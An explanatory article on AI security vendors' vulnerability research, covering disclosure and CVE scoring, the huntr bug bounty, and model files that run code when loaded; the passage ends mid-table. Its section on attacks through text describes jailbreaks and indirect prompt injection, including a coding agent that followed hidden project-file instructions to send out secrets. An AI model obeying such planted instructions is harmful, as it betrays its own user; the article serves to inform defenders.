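# Vulnerability research and disclosures by commercial AI security vendors

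## How software flaws are reported, and who the AI security vendors are

AI security vendors are companies that sell products or services to protect AI systems. Some sell scanners that inspect a trained model before anyone loads it, or filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Others agree with a customer to attack its system and find weak points. The field is young. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* lists 466 companies, 268 of them founded from 2023 to 2025.

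Many of these companies also publish research on flaws in machine learning software, in the files that store trained models and in the tools that AI agents use, and they announce ways to bypass the safeguards of leading models. This work leads developers to fix flaws, but it is also advertising, since the company that reports a flaw usually sells a product that protects against it. The vendors took their reporting procedures, numbering and severity scores from the wider software industry, so it helps to understand first how ordinary software flaws are reported.

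### One flaw, from discovery to publication

In 2025 the research team at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined part of NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, an open-source program that runs trained models and answers requests to them. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes flaws in how the server handles shared memory. One part of Triton runs as a separate process and exchanges data with the main server through a block of shared memory with an unguessable name. An outsider who sent an oversized request got back an error message containing that name. Triton also lets clients point it to a memory block of their own, which saves copying large inputs over the network, but it didn't check that the block belonged to the client. The outsider could therefore submit the leaked name and read or overwrite the server's private memory. According to Wiz, an attacker could then corrupt the server's internal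 data until the machine ran the attacker's code, without needing a password at any step.

Wiz reported the chain privately to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day. On 4 August, 81 days after the report, NVIDIA released a fixed version with a security bulletin, and Wiz published its own account the same day. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Private reporting keeps attackers from learning of a flaw before users can fix it, and the prospect of publication gives the developer a reason to hurry.

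NVIDIA also gave the chain three CVE numbers. A CVE record is a public, uniquely numbered entry for one software vulnerability in the CVE Program's catalogue, so that bulletins, scanners and news stories can all refer to the same flaw. The program roughly defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within a stated scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first chance to assign a number, and that is usually the developer. The program leaves disclosure policy to its members but lists common elements, including an attempt to notify the developer and an embargo while the developer prepares a fix.

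Many developers are not CNAs. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that acts as a CNA of last resort, assigns numbers to flaws in their products. It prefers that the developer make the request, but accepts one from the finder if the developer is unwilling or does not answer. Security companies can also become CNAs. HiddenLayer (2023), an AI security vendor, announced in December 2023 that it had become one, which lets it number flaws in other companies' software. But if a developer that is itself a CNA denies that an unpublished flaw exists, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure. If the developer admits the flaw but declines to number it, a research company with the right scope may assign the number itself.

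Next comes severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the scorer answers eight questions: whether an attacker can strike over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account, whether a victim has to do something, whether the damage spreads to other components, and how badly each of confidentiality, integrity and availability suffers. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), the record for the most serious Triton flaw, NVIDIA rated all three kinds of damage high, which contributes 5.87 points. Ease of attack contributes the rest:

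8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.44 (difficult attack) × 0.85 (no account) × 0.85 (no victim action) = 2.22

The sum is 8.09, which CVSS rounds up to 8.1, so the flaw is rated "high". A scorer has to judge how difficult the attack is, and the entry in the vulnerability database OSV, *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), rates it as easy. That single difference raises the weight from 0.44 to 0.77 and ease of attack to 3.89, so the same bug scores 9.8, which is "critical".

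Wiz called its chain of three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server critical. NVIDIA scored each flaw below that level, at 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9 according to BeyondMachines. Wiz's label is defensible, because CVSS scores are usually given to individual flaws and a chain can do more damage than any one of them. Infosecurity Magazine also used "critical" in its headline, *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*.

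A vendor that is also a CNA can score its own discoveries, so it may be tempted to inflate the scores. As a partial check, the US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), compares the CVSS values CNAs assign with those its own analysts assign. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer* (2025) reports agreement on 157 of 176 values, or 89.2%. In one disagreement, HiddenLayer gave the less severe rating because it thought the attacker needed an account, while the NIST analyst thought no account was needed.

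The CVE record for the Triton flaw appeared on 6 August, two days after the bulletin. The current rules require publication within 72 hours and recommend it within 24. The record does not name Wiz, and its field for how the flaw was discovered reads "unknown". Wiz's post and press coverage identify the company as the finder.

### Attacks that work through text

AI security vendors also publish attacks that work through the text a language model reads. Unlike the flaws in Triton, these may involve no faulty lines of code that a programmer can correct. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a school's homework helper might decline to write whole essays, but produce one when a pupil asks for a short story in which a teacher reads a perfect essay aloud.

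Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation. For example, if a shop uses a model to translate customers' messages into French, a customer could tell it to write a poem about a cat instead. The injection succeeds if the model writes the poem. Prompt injection is indirect when the text is in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads. A hotel's website could include white text on a white background telling AI assistants to rank the hotel first. A traveller who asked an assistant to compare hotels would not see the instruction.

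Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, since in both the person typing is breaking the rules. An indirect injection makes the model act against its own user, who may have only opened a file. An October 2025 entry in HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* describes one such case in Windsurf, an AI coding tool. Windsurf followed instructions inside project files without asking permission, so an attacker could hide a few lines there that made it collect passwords and other secrets and send them out in web requests.

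A guardrail is a filter outside the model that screens its inputs or outputs. A bank might pass every chatbot answer through a filter that blanks out anything resembling a card number. Guardrails are a large part of what AI security vendors sell, and like other software, they have bugs. In 2024 HiddenLayer reported that a library called Guardrails, used to build such filters, would run code that an attacker had hidden in a configuration file.

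A flaw in Windsurf's file-handling tools received a CVE number in the same batch of advisories, while the hidden-instruction problem received only HiddenLayer's own reference number. Security specialists still disagree about which failures of AI models should receive a CVE record.

### The companies and who owns them now

HiddenLayer, of Austin, Texas, publishes research on model files, coding agents and jailbreaks, and remains independent. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported its latest funding round in September 2026. Most of the other companies whose research drew attention have been sold. Protect AI, of Seattle, made scanners for models and owned huntr, a bug bounty for machine learning software. Robust Intelligence tested models for weaknesses before customers deployed them. Lakera sells guardrails. Invariant Labs, a small Swiss company,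 studied AI agents and the tools they call. Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. SPLX and Promptfoo specialised in attack tests, and Promptfoo released its tool as open source.

| Company | Buyer | Announced | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | about $500 million |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
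| Apex Security | Tenable | May 2025 | about $105 million |
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | June 2025 | |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | about $250 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 | $300–350 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | about $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million |
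| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | |
| Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | |

The prices come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and several are estimates. Software Strategies Blog (2026) puts Protect AI's price closer to $500 million. The 2025 dates are from Security Careers Help, an anonymous website. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) covered the Promptfoo deal, SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) covered the Enkrypt deal, and Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026) covered the most recent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also completed its purchase of Wiz in March 2026 for $32 billion, far more than any deal in the table.

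Prompt Security counts 37 acquisitions in the field so far, 20 of them in 2026. Nearly all the buyers in the table are established security or infrastructure companies that wanted an AI product to sell to existing customers. The exception is OpenAI, which makes models and whose acquisition, Promptfoo, tests them.

### What publishing brings in

The Triton post is a typical example of how a vendor uses a finding to win business. Along with the technical account, it includes a way for Wiz customers to detect vulnerable servers. Further down the page, Wiz offers a personal demonstration of its product beside praise from three customers' security chiefs. The press spread Wiz's account further, and Infosecurity Magazine's story reproduced its list of four possible consequences, from model theft to attacks deeper in the network, almost word for word.

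HiddenLayer arranges its website the same way. Its *Innovation Hub* has research posts, CVE advisories, product articles and press appearances on one page, with a form that collects visitors' email addresses. Research also contributes directly to the products, because each new attack is an example that a detector can learn to catch. Lakera built a public game, Gandalf, in which players try to get a password out of a model, and collected many real prompt injection attempts from it.

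Conferences bring vendors both publicity and recruits. Protect AI announced its purchase of the bug bounty huntr in August 2023 while sponsoring Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and sent its head of threat research to chair a panel on bug hunting at DEF CON, a hacker convention held the same week. The company advertised huntr's network of more than 10,000 researchers. Companies also acquire talent by buying vendors. In *Agentic AI Security*, the commentator kenhuangus describes the purchase of Invariant Labs as one of several deals driven by talent.

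It is hard to say how much of the vendors' income comes from research. HiddenLayer's recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars, with more than 90% of the growth coming from new customers, according to *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Those customers may have read a HiddenLayer disclosure, or they may just have needed a filter for their chatbots. Gartner, a market research firm, expects companies to spend $2.83 billion on AI security tools in 2026, 83% more than the year before. Growth that fast also raises the revenue of vendors that publish no research.

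This business model is much older than the AI companies. Antivirus firms have long published analyses of new viruses alongside the updates that block them. In 2005 TippingPoint, which made network security equipment, started the Zero Day Initiative. The program pays outside researchers for unpublished flaws and passes the details to the developer, and TippingPoint's customers can be protected before a flaw becomes public. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, later bought TippingPoint. In February 2013 Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, published a report that traced a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese military. By the end of that year, FireEye had bought Mandiant for about $1 billion.

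These older programmes now also cover AI software. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a library of image models. The initiative told the maintainers on 5 February 2026 and published on 30 July, after a fix. It waited 175 days, more than twice as long as Wiz waited for NVIDIA.

### Five questions for any disclosure

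An accurate disclosure can add little, and even an important one can have an exaggerated label. When judging a disclosure, it helps to ask whether the finding was new, whether others can reproduce it, whether it led to a fix, whether attackers used it, and what the publisher gained.

It can be hard to establish that a finding is new. On 3 June 2025, 19 days after Wiz's report, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Sea Security reported an error message in Triton's shared memory code that leaked sensitive information (Zero Day Initiative, 2025). NVIDIA addressed both reports in the same bulletin. Near-simultaneous finds reduce the credit a finder receives, but they also suggest that an attacker could have found the flaw too, which strengthens the case for a quick repair. The CVE catalogue gives a rough way to spot repeated reports of software flaws, but jailbreaks have no register of comparable standing,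 so a technique presented as new may be an old one under another name.

A report that nobody can reproduce wastes the developer's time and teaches everyone else nothing. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on flaws found with AI, where maintainers complained of long, polished reports about bugs that did not exist. Stig Palmquist, who spoke for Perl's software archive, asked for the minimum needed to understand and reproduce a problem, preferably with a test and a proposed patch. Publishing full details can also help attackers, though. Wiz explained how to reach Triton's private memory but withheld the last steps to a takeover, so for that claim outsiders had to rely on Wiz and on NVIDIA's statement that code execution "might" follow.

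Reporting a flaw makes users safer only if someone fixes it. At the forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA argued that finding flaws has become easy and that validating and repairing them is now the harder job. For ordinary software, the fix is often a new version. HiddenLayer's *1-click DOM XSS via Unsanitized innerHTML* (2026) covers three flaws in Netron, a program for viewing the structure of models, and directs users to version 9.1.3. A change that makes a model refuse one wording of a request is a much weaker repair, because another wording may still work.

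A software flaw causes actual harm only when someone exploits it. Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence told the forum that the number of published flaws is growing far faster than the number that attackers use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation for the main Triton flaw on 6 August, two days after Wiz's post, so the entry does not cover any later exploitation.

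A publisher's commercial interest doesn't show whether a finding is true, but it is a reason to check the severity label, the choice of target and any conclusion that promotes a product more carefully. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the forum that reports written with AI help can overstate severity, and other participants complained of "branded-flaw hype". Commercial interest can also discourage disclosure, because a vendor that tests models for the public may find it awkward to embarrass a paying customer. CFi.CN reports that HiddenLayer's customers include a developer of frontier models with more than 700 million weekly users.

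## huntr, a bug bounty for machine learning software

From 2023 to 2026 the website huntr paid outside researchers to find flaws in the open-source software that people use to build and run AI models. Its owners in those years, first Protect AI and then Palo Alto Networks, sold security products for the same kind of software. The researchers' findings led to more than 750 CVE records, most of them for types of bugs that web developers have known about for decades. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, received more reports than they could check, and at the end of June 2026 huntr stopped accepting reports on open-source software.

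### From all open-source software to AI software

Adam Nygate, founder of 418Sec, started the site as huntr.dev in 2020 and accepted reports on open-source software in general. The site became a CNA the next year, as the CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021) records. By 2022 it was the fifth-largest CNA, according to Protect AI.

When Protect AI bought huntr in August 2023, it dropped every project unrelated to AI. For the remaining projects, huntr offered up to ten times the usual bounty for flaws that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data. The first contest offered $50,000 for work on Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library of models. Ordinary software bugs still qualified if they affected AI systems, and they eventually made up most of huntr's output.

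Palo Alto Networks took over huntr in July 2025 as part of its purchase of Protect AI.

### The life of a report

Huntr changed its rules several times. Under its *Participation Guidelines* as of September 2025, a researcher who found a flaw filled in a form, explained how they had installed the software and attached a short program demonstrating the attack. Only the researcher, the maintainers and huntr's administrators could read the report at this stage.

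Next, huntr invited the maintainer to confirm or reject the flaw. If the maintainer confirmed it, the researcher earned a bounty and huntr assigned a CVE number if appropriate. If the maintainer didn't answer, huntr's staff ruled on the report within 45 days. The software directory ToolMage describes another version of the rules, which gave the maintainer 31 days. After that, the staff might rule on reports of high or critical severity.

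A maintainer who fixed the flaw also earned a bounty. Huntr paid once a month, usually on the 25th. The report and any CVE record went into the queue for publication 90 days after submission, but a maintainer could ask for more time.

Huntr's staff could overrule a maintainer who didn't want a CVE record, though they promised to do so only when a flaw seriously endangered many users. They usually rejected reports about test code or outdated components. They also excluded flaws in anything that belonged to Protect AI, huntr's owner, and sent researchers to a separate disclosure policy for those.

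### Familiar bugs in new software

huntr published 758 CVE records between 2023 and June 2026, according to RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?*, a profile built from public CVE data. About seven in ten were rated critical (154) or high (372). The products that appear most often are Lunary, LoLLMs and AnythingLLM, all applications for working with language models.

Ayala and Garcia (2025) studied the reports submitted to huntr in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* and presented preliminary results as a poster at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Huntr had no complete public list of reports, so they collected up to 100 of the most recent ones from each project. Their AI group covers reports from the end of September 2023 to February 2025, and their comparison group covers reports on other software from the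 two years before Protect AI's changes. The full collection has 6,427 reports, including some that reviewers had dismissed as spam or as merely informative.

Five types of flaw were the most common in the AI group:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Requests a file name that leads out of the permitted folder | 11.3% |
| Improper access control | Opens or changes data that should be off limits | 7.6% |
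| Denial of service | Sends requests that exhaust the server | 5.9% |
| Command injection | Hides operating system commands in ordinary input | 5.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Leaves a script on a web page, which runs in other visitors' browsers | 4.2% |

None of these is specific to machine learning. Ayala and Garcia contrast them with the top ten machine learning risks of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, whose experts had concentrated on attacks such as poisoned training data. A program that stores or serves models is usually also a web application, with logins, uploads and a folder full of files, so its developers can make the same mistakes as the developers of an online shop.

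One example is MLflow, a tool with a web interface that teams use to store and track their models. In its first monthly report on huntr's findings, Protect AI (2023) described how an attacker without a password could use MLflow's function for fetching stored files to read other files on the same server, including the keys to a company's cloud account. Another flaw let the attacker overwrite files, which made it possible to add their own login key and take over the machine. Two months later, according to OODA Loop, Protect AI announced four more critical flaws in MLflow, which the developers fixed in version 2.9.2.

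The November 2023 report listed 15 flaws, eight of them critical. Maintainers had fixed nine. Four of the six unfixed flaws were critical, and for these Protect AI could only advise users to restrict access to the software. It had told the maintainers at least 45 days before publication, whereas huntr's 2025 guidelines allowed 90 days. The post linked to scanners and exploits, which let readers test their own systems but were also available to attackers.

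The same report included a command injection flaw in Ray, a program that distributes model training across many computers. Ray's web dashboard took a value from the requested URL and ran it as part of a command. Ray's developer, Anyscale, fixed the flaw but objected to calling it a vulnerability. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explained that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can reach the dashboard can already ask it to run a program, so the bug gives them no new abilities. Anyscale expects users to block outsiders from the whole cluster.

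That argument is sound for the injection flaw, but many users did not keep strangers away. The security firm Bishop Fox had separately reported that Ray's interface for submitting jobs had no login. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, attackers have exploited this since September 2023. Anyscale initially declined to add a login because it feared that users would trust the login too much, then promised one as an extra layer of defence. Fixing the flaw reported through huntr therefore did little to protect an exposed Ray cluster, since attackers could still submit their own jobs.

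There is little evidence that attackers used the flaws to which huntr assigned CVE numbers. In June 2026 none of them was in CISA's catalogue of flaws with confirmed exploitation, according to RadicalNotion.AI. RadicalNotion.AI's *anyscale ray Vulnerabilities* notes that CISA added a Ray flaw on 17 August. This was probably the missing login. However, the catalogue is a conservative measure because it omits attacks that nobody noticed, and Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in Ray* (2024) lists a public exploit for the dashboard flaw.

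### Half of the flaws stayed open

Ayala and Garcia found that maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of the flaws in other software. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing patches for AI projects, but this is doubtful because developers fix a path traversal bug in a model server in much the same way as in any other web application.

How huntr published reports probably explains more of it. After the 2023 purchase, huntr said its first goal was a review process that would let it publish reports even when a maintainer was uncooperative or silent. This suggests that many neglected reports had previously stayed private, in which case the older public reports would mostly describe flaws that somebody had already fixed. Maintainers had also had more time to fix the older flaws. Even so, a fix rate of about one half is poor for flaws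 whose details are public.

Reviews of AI reports took 85.7 days on average, longer than reviews of the general open-source reports examined in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025). More than four in five of the AI report reviews ended one to three months after submission, and hardly any ended sooner. This clustering suggests that huntr's own deadlines often determined when reviews ended.

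The poster also shows that 72.2% of the AI flaws were high or critical, compared with 24.6% of all flaws in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in 2022. AI software may be less secure than other software, but huntr also paid more for severe flaws, so its researchers had an incentive to look for them and to argue for high scores.

In the AI group, 44.4% of the CVE numbers were missing from the NVD, which many security tools use. A company could therefore run a flawed version of an AI tool, scan its systems regularly and never receive an alert. Ayala and Garcia partly blame a backlog in NIST's work on the database.

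### Complaints about severity

In June 2024 huntr published a CVE record for PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks. When several computers train a model together, one part of PyTorch lets them call functions on each other. The record described a flaw that let one computer in such a group run any command on the coordinating computer. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480*, the severity score was 10.0, the highest possible. That score assumes an attacker can reach the system over a network and exploit the flaw easily without an account. SecurityWeek reported it as a critical vulnerability.

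PyTorch's developers disputed the record. Their security policy warns users to run these distributed features only on networks they trust, so a computer that can send such calls already has permission to run code. Anyscale made the same argument about Ray. On 1 October 2024 Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, closed the matter for the Debian operating system, calling it a "non-issue" and hoping that the CVE record would disappear. Huntr withdrew the record the next day, according to the change history in the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-5480*. By then it had carried the maximum score for almost four months.

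Huntr then published a similar record for the same part of PyTorch in March 2025. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* lists a score of 9.8 and shows that the record had been rejected by 1 April.

These are two of several hundred records, and huntr corrected both. But they concern one of the most widely used AI libraries, and the second came months after the developers had won the argument over the first. Huntr's reviewers probably paid too little attention to how developers intended people to use their software. Still, the attacks on exposed Ray clusters show that developers cannot settle every such dispute with a line in their security policy.

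### Complaints about volume

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports many open-source projects, had evaluated huntr reports as a courtesy but had stopped by June 2026. Its security team wrote in *huntr.com discontinued* that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most of the reports the foundation received from any source now involved a language model, but those from huntr seemed especially careless. The foundation told huntr about its decision and received no response.

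Apache's experience suggests that the money was part of the problem. Reporters could use the same language models through either channel, but the foundation's own channel paid nothing and received better reports. The foundation also suspected that researchers had moved to huntr as other bounties closed. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, ended their bounty on another platform in January 2026. They wanted to remove the incentive for false reports, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, and they continued to accept reports without paying for them.

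Big companies had the same trouble. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that Google had suspended its bounty for open-source software because of a flood of AI submissions. Volunteers had little chance of keeping up if Google could not.

Huntr had expected some of this. In 2023 it penalised people who sent spam, let maintainers filter out reports on certain files or types of flaw, and promised that maintainers would soon be able to block reporters with a poor reputation. It also paid maintainers, which few bounties do, but only for fixing flaws. They earned nothing for showing that a report was wrong, which was the work that grew fastest.

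Machine-written reports can also be right. The security company Aisle used its AI agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, the cryptographic library used for much of the internet's encryption, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Protect AI itself had released Vulnhuntr, a free tool that searches code for flaws with a language model. But anyone can now produce a plausible report in minutes, and checking it still takes someone who knows the software. Under huntr's rules, that person was usually the maintainer.

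Huntr came to agree with its critics, and when it announced the closure it gave the burden on maintainers as a major reason. It accepted no new reports on open-source software after 30 June 2026 and froze the queue on 31 July. Reports it had not processed by then remain private, and huntr will not pay bounties for them. Some may describe real flaws that no maintainer has looked at. Huntr advised maintainers to use another service, such as GitHub's, for future reports. It kept open one older programme, which covers flaws in the file formats used to share trained models.

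### Pwn2Own's AI category

Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, has also paid for flaws in AI products since 2025. Two of that year's discoveries were again conventional software bugs: a critical memory error in the database Redis and a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to graphics processors.

The 2026 contest took place in Berlin in May. According to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), teams attacked ten of the 13 possible AI targets. The targets included programs for running models locally, databases for AI applications, and the coding agents Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both teams that attacked Cursor succeeded. Four teams attacked Claude Code, two of them with flaws that someone else had already shown at the contest. The only team that attacked Oracle's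 AI database failed. All contestants, including those who attacked browsers and operating systems, earned a little under $1.3 million in total.

Language models were as common at Pwn2Own as among huntr's reporters. Every team that Trend Micro's writer spoke to had used one, and those who searched for bugs with coding agents complained of many false positives. The teams have to discard these themselves before the contest, because each entry needs a working exploit and a written explanation. The developer therefore hears only about attacks that succeed.

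The contest is much narrower, though, since it tests only a short list of popular products once a year, and in 2026 the organisers turned some applicants away. Huntr's CVE records cover products from about a hundred developers, many of them small projects that no contest would choose. An open bounty is one of the few ways to pay anyone to examine such software, but its maintainers are also the least able to deal with a large number of reports.

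### What the owners gained

Protect AI used the findings for publicity, and its monthly reports gave news sites lists of serious flaws. In June 2024, SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* covered a report of 32 flaws, including one in NVIDIA's Triton. In October, *Security Vulnerabilities in Open-Source AI and ML Models Exposed* (Apostol, 2024) covered more than three dozen others. Protect AI also launched Sightline, a database of AI vulnerabilities with an early warning system, in May 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

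Palo Alto Networks also used the reports in a product, a scanner that checks model files for hidden threats and is sold as part of its Prisma AIRS security suite. The scanner's manual, *Reporting New Threats*, credits the detection to a dataset that huntr's community of more than 16,000 researchers helps to build. It presents as a selling point that many of these threats will not appear in the National Vulnerability Database. The company does publish some of its results, rating every public model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as safe, unsafe or suspicious.

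Since June 2026, huntr has run contests in place of its open-source bounty. Huntr's *Inside Job* (2026), which ended in September, offered $15,000 in prizes for tricking three AI assistants into revealing secrets. In one task, contestants posed as customers of a fashion shop and tried to make the shop's support assistant list its internal tools. Shorter prompts earned a higher rank. Contestants had to type every attack by hand, and huntr banned anyone who used automated tools. The assistants are simulations, so a successful attack gives outside developers nothing to fix, whereas Mozilla's 0DIN bounty pays for attacks on models in real products.

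The new terms also give Palo Alto Networks more control over researchers' findings. Under huntr's *Participation Terms*, as of June 2026, contributors transfer all intellectual property rights in their submissions to the company, which may build them into products. Contributors may use their own work for non-commercial research and teaching but may not disclose it to anyone else. Successful prompts are useful to a company that sells guardrails, as Lakera found with its password game. Under the old rules, Protect AI's competitors could read each published report and use it to improve their own products.

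## Model files that run code when loaded

The bounty that huntr kept open is for flaws in model files. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, but several popular file formats also store instructions, and the program that loads the model runs them. An attacker can therefore upload a model to Hugging Face that works as advertised and also copies the passwords of anyone who loads it.

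### A pickle file is a small program

Python, the language of most machine learning software, has a built-in tool called pickle for saving objects to a file. PyTorch made pickle its official way to save models in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), and much of the industry followed.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter keeps its work on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. Most instructions do simple things, such as putting the number 3 on the stack or collecting the top items into a list. But one instruction looks up a function by name in any Python library on the computer and puts it on the stack, and another calls that function with arguments from the stack. When the instructions end, the item on top is the loaded object.

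Pickle needs to call functions because Python can't rebuild every object from plain data. To restore a grid of weights, for example, PyTorch has to call a function that arranges raw bytes into rows and columns. But pickle doesn't restrict which function a file may call. A harmless file could contain these steps:

1. Find `print`, the function that shows text on the screen.
2. Put the text "Hello" on the stack.
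3. Wrap the text as a set of arguments.
4. Call the function with those arguments.
5. Stop.

Loading this file prints "Hello" on the screen, although the user only asked Python to open a file. If the first step instead named a function that runs operating system commands, the text could be any command, and Python would run it with the user's permissions.

Writing a model file that runs code when loaded takes little skill. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a programmer can give an object a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and its arguments, and pickle copies both into the file. An attacker can also add these instructions to someone else's working model, which still loads and answers normally.

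### Keras Lambda layers and safetensors

Keras, another library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive whose main part is a text file listing the network's layers and their settings. This file can also contain code, though it looks safer than pickle because it seems only to describe the model. Lambda layers let a programmer use any short function as a layer, such as one that halves every number. Such a function isn't part of the Keras library, so Keras stores its compiled code in the text file and restores it on loading. An attacker can put any code there. The vulnerability is CVE-2024-3660, and huntr's *Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization* explains it. Since version 2.13, Keras has had a "safe mode", on by default, that refuses to restore these functions.

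Hugging Face released a stricter format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and the information needed to arrange them. It can't contain functions or layers, so the loader has no code from the file to run. But the file also can't describe how the model computes its answers, so users need either a library that already implements the model's design or separate code from the model's author. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the separate code used with weights-only files can also be malicious.

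The move to safetensors created a new weakness. Hugging Face ran a service that converted older models to the format, and a bot proposed the converted files to the models' owners. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that it could use a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate the bot. An attacker could then propose changes to any model whose owner trusted the bot, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

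### A warning from 2011

Kellas and colleagues date public warnings about pickle to 2011, when Marco Slaviero of the security company SensePost gave a Black Hat talk on writing attack code in pickle's own instructions. HiddenLayer was founded about a decade later, and none of the vendors discovered the danger. Python's documentation also warns users about pickle.

PyTorch chose the pickle format anyway because it was convenient, and many models still use it. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% contained models only in that format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, though many also offered a safetensors copy, so a download doesn't mean someone loaded the pickle file.

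Vendors looked for attacks and tested the protections. In early 2024 JFrog, which sells tools for storing and distributing software, found a model on Hugging Face that connected to an outside server when loaded. JFrog considered this more than a demonstration, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024). After the model disappeared from the site, JFrog found the same code in other models, one with a nearly identical name.

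### Safe modes that were not safe

PyTorch's protection is a loading option called `weights_only`, introduced in 2022. When it is on, the interpreter calls only functions from a short list that PyTorch considers necessary for restoring weights. PyTorch's documentation presented this as the safe way to load a model. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* records that Ji'an Zhou later found that a file could run commands even with the option on. PyTorch had fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0 by the time the CVE record appeared on 18 April 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 9.3 on CVSS version 4 and 9.8 on version 3. The flaw was serious because it exposed people who had turned the option on as a precaution. CISA's assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists no exploitation.

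Keras's safe mode blocked stored code in Lambda layers, but the text file also names the Python module and class for each layer, and Keras imported whatever the file named. An attacker could name a Python function that starts other programs and supply its arguments, and Keras would run the command while assembling the network. Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, limited imports to Keras's own modules. The CVE record for the flaw, CVE-2025-1550, followed a week later.

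Several people found the flaw, or one very close to it, at about the same time. Digregorio and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano reported it through coordinated disclosure, which led to the CVE number. JFrog and the researcher Peng Zhou each told Keras about a way to get the same result through Lambda layers. In *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, huntr credits its contributor Akçam with finding the flaw before Google filed the CVE record.

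Akçam was seeking a bounty from huntr's program for model file flaws, which began in October 2024. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offered up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files and up to $3,000 for other formats. Huntr did not promise a CVE number or a publication date. By April 2025 it had received more than 200 reports, and Protect AI had built them into Guardian, the commercial scanner that checks models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* says that Guardian alerted users to models affected by CVE-2025-1550 before the flaw was public. Everyone else needed a fix from the Keras developers, and neither of huntr's posts says when those developers learned of the flaw.

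The fix in version 3.9 was incomplete, and four more ways around safe mode followed:

| Flaw | How the file gets around safe mode | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Names any Python function as a layer | 7.3 | Digregorio and colleagues |
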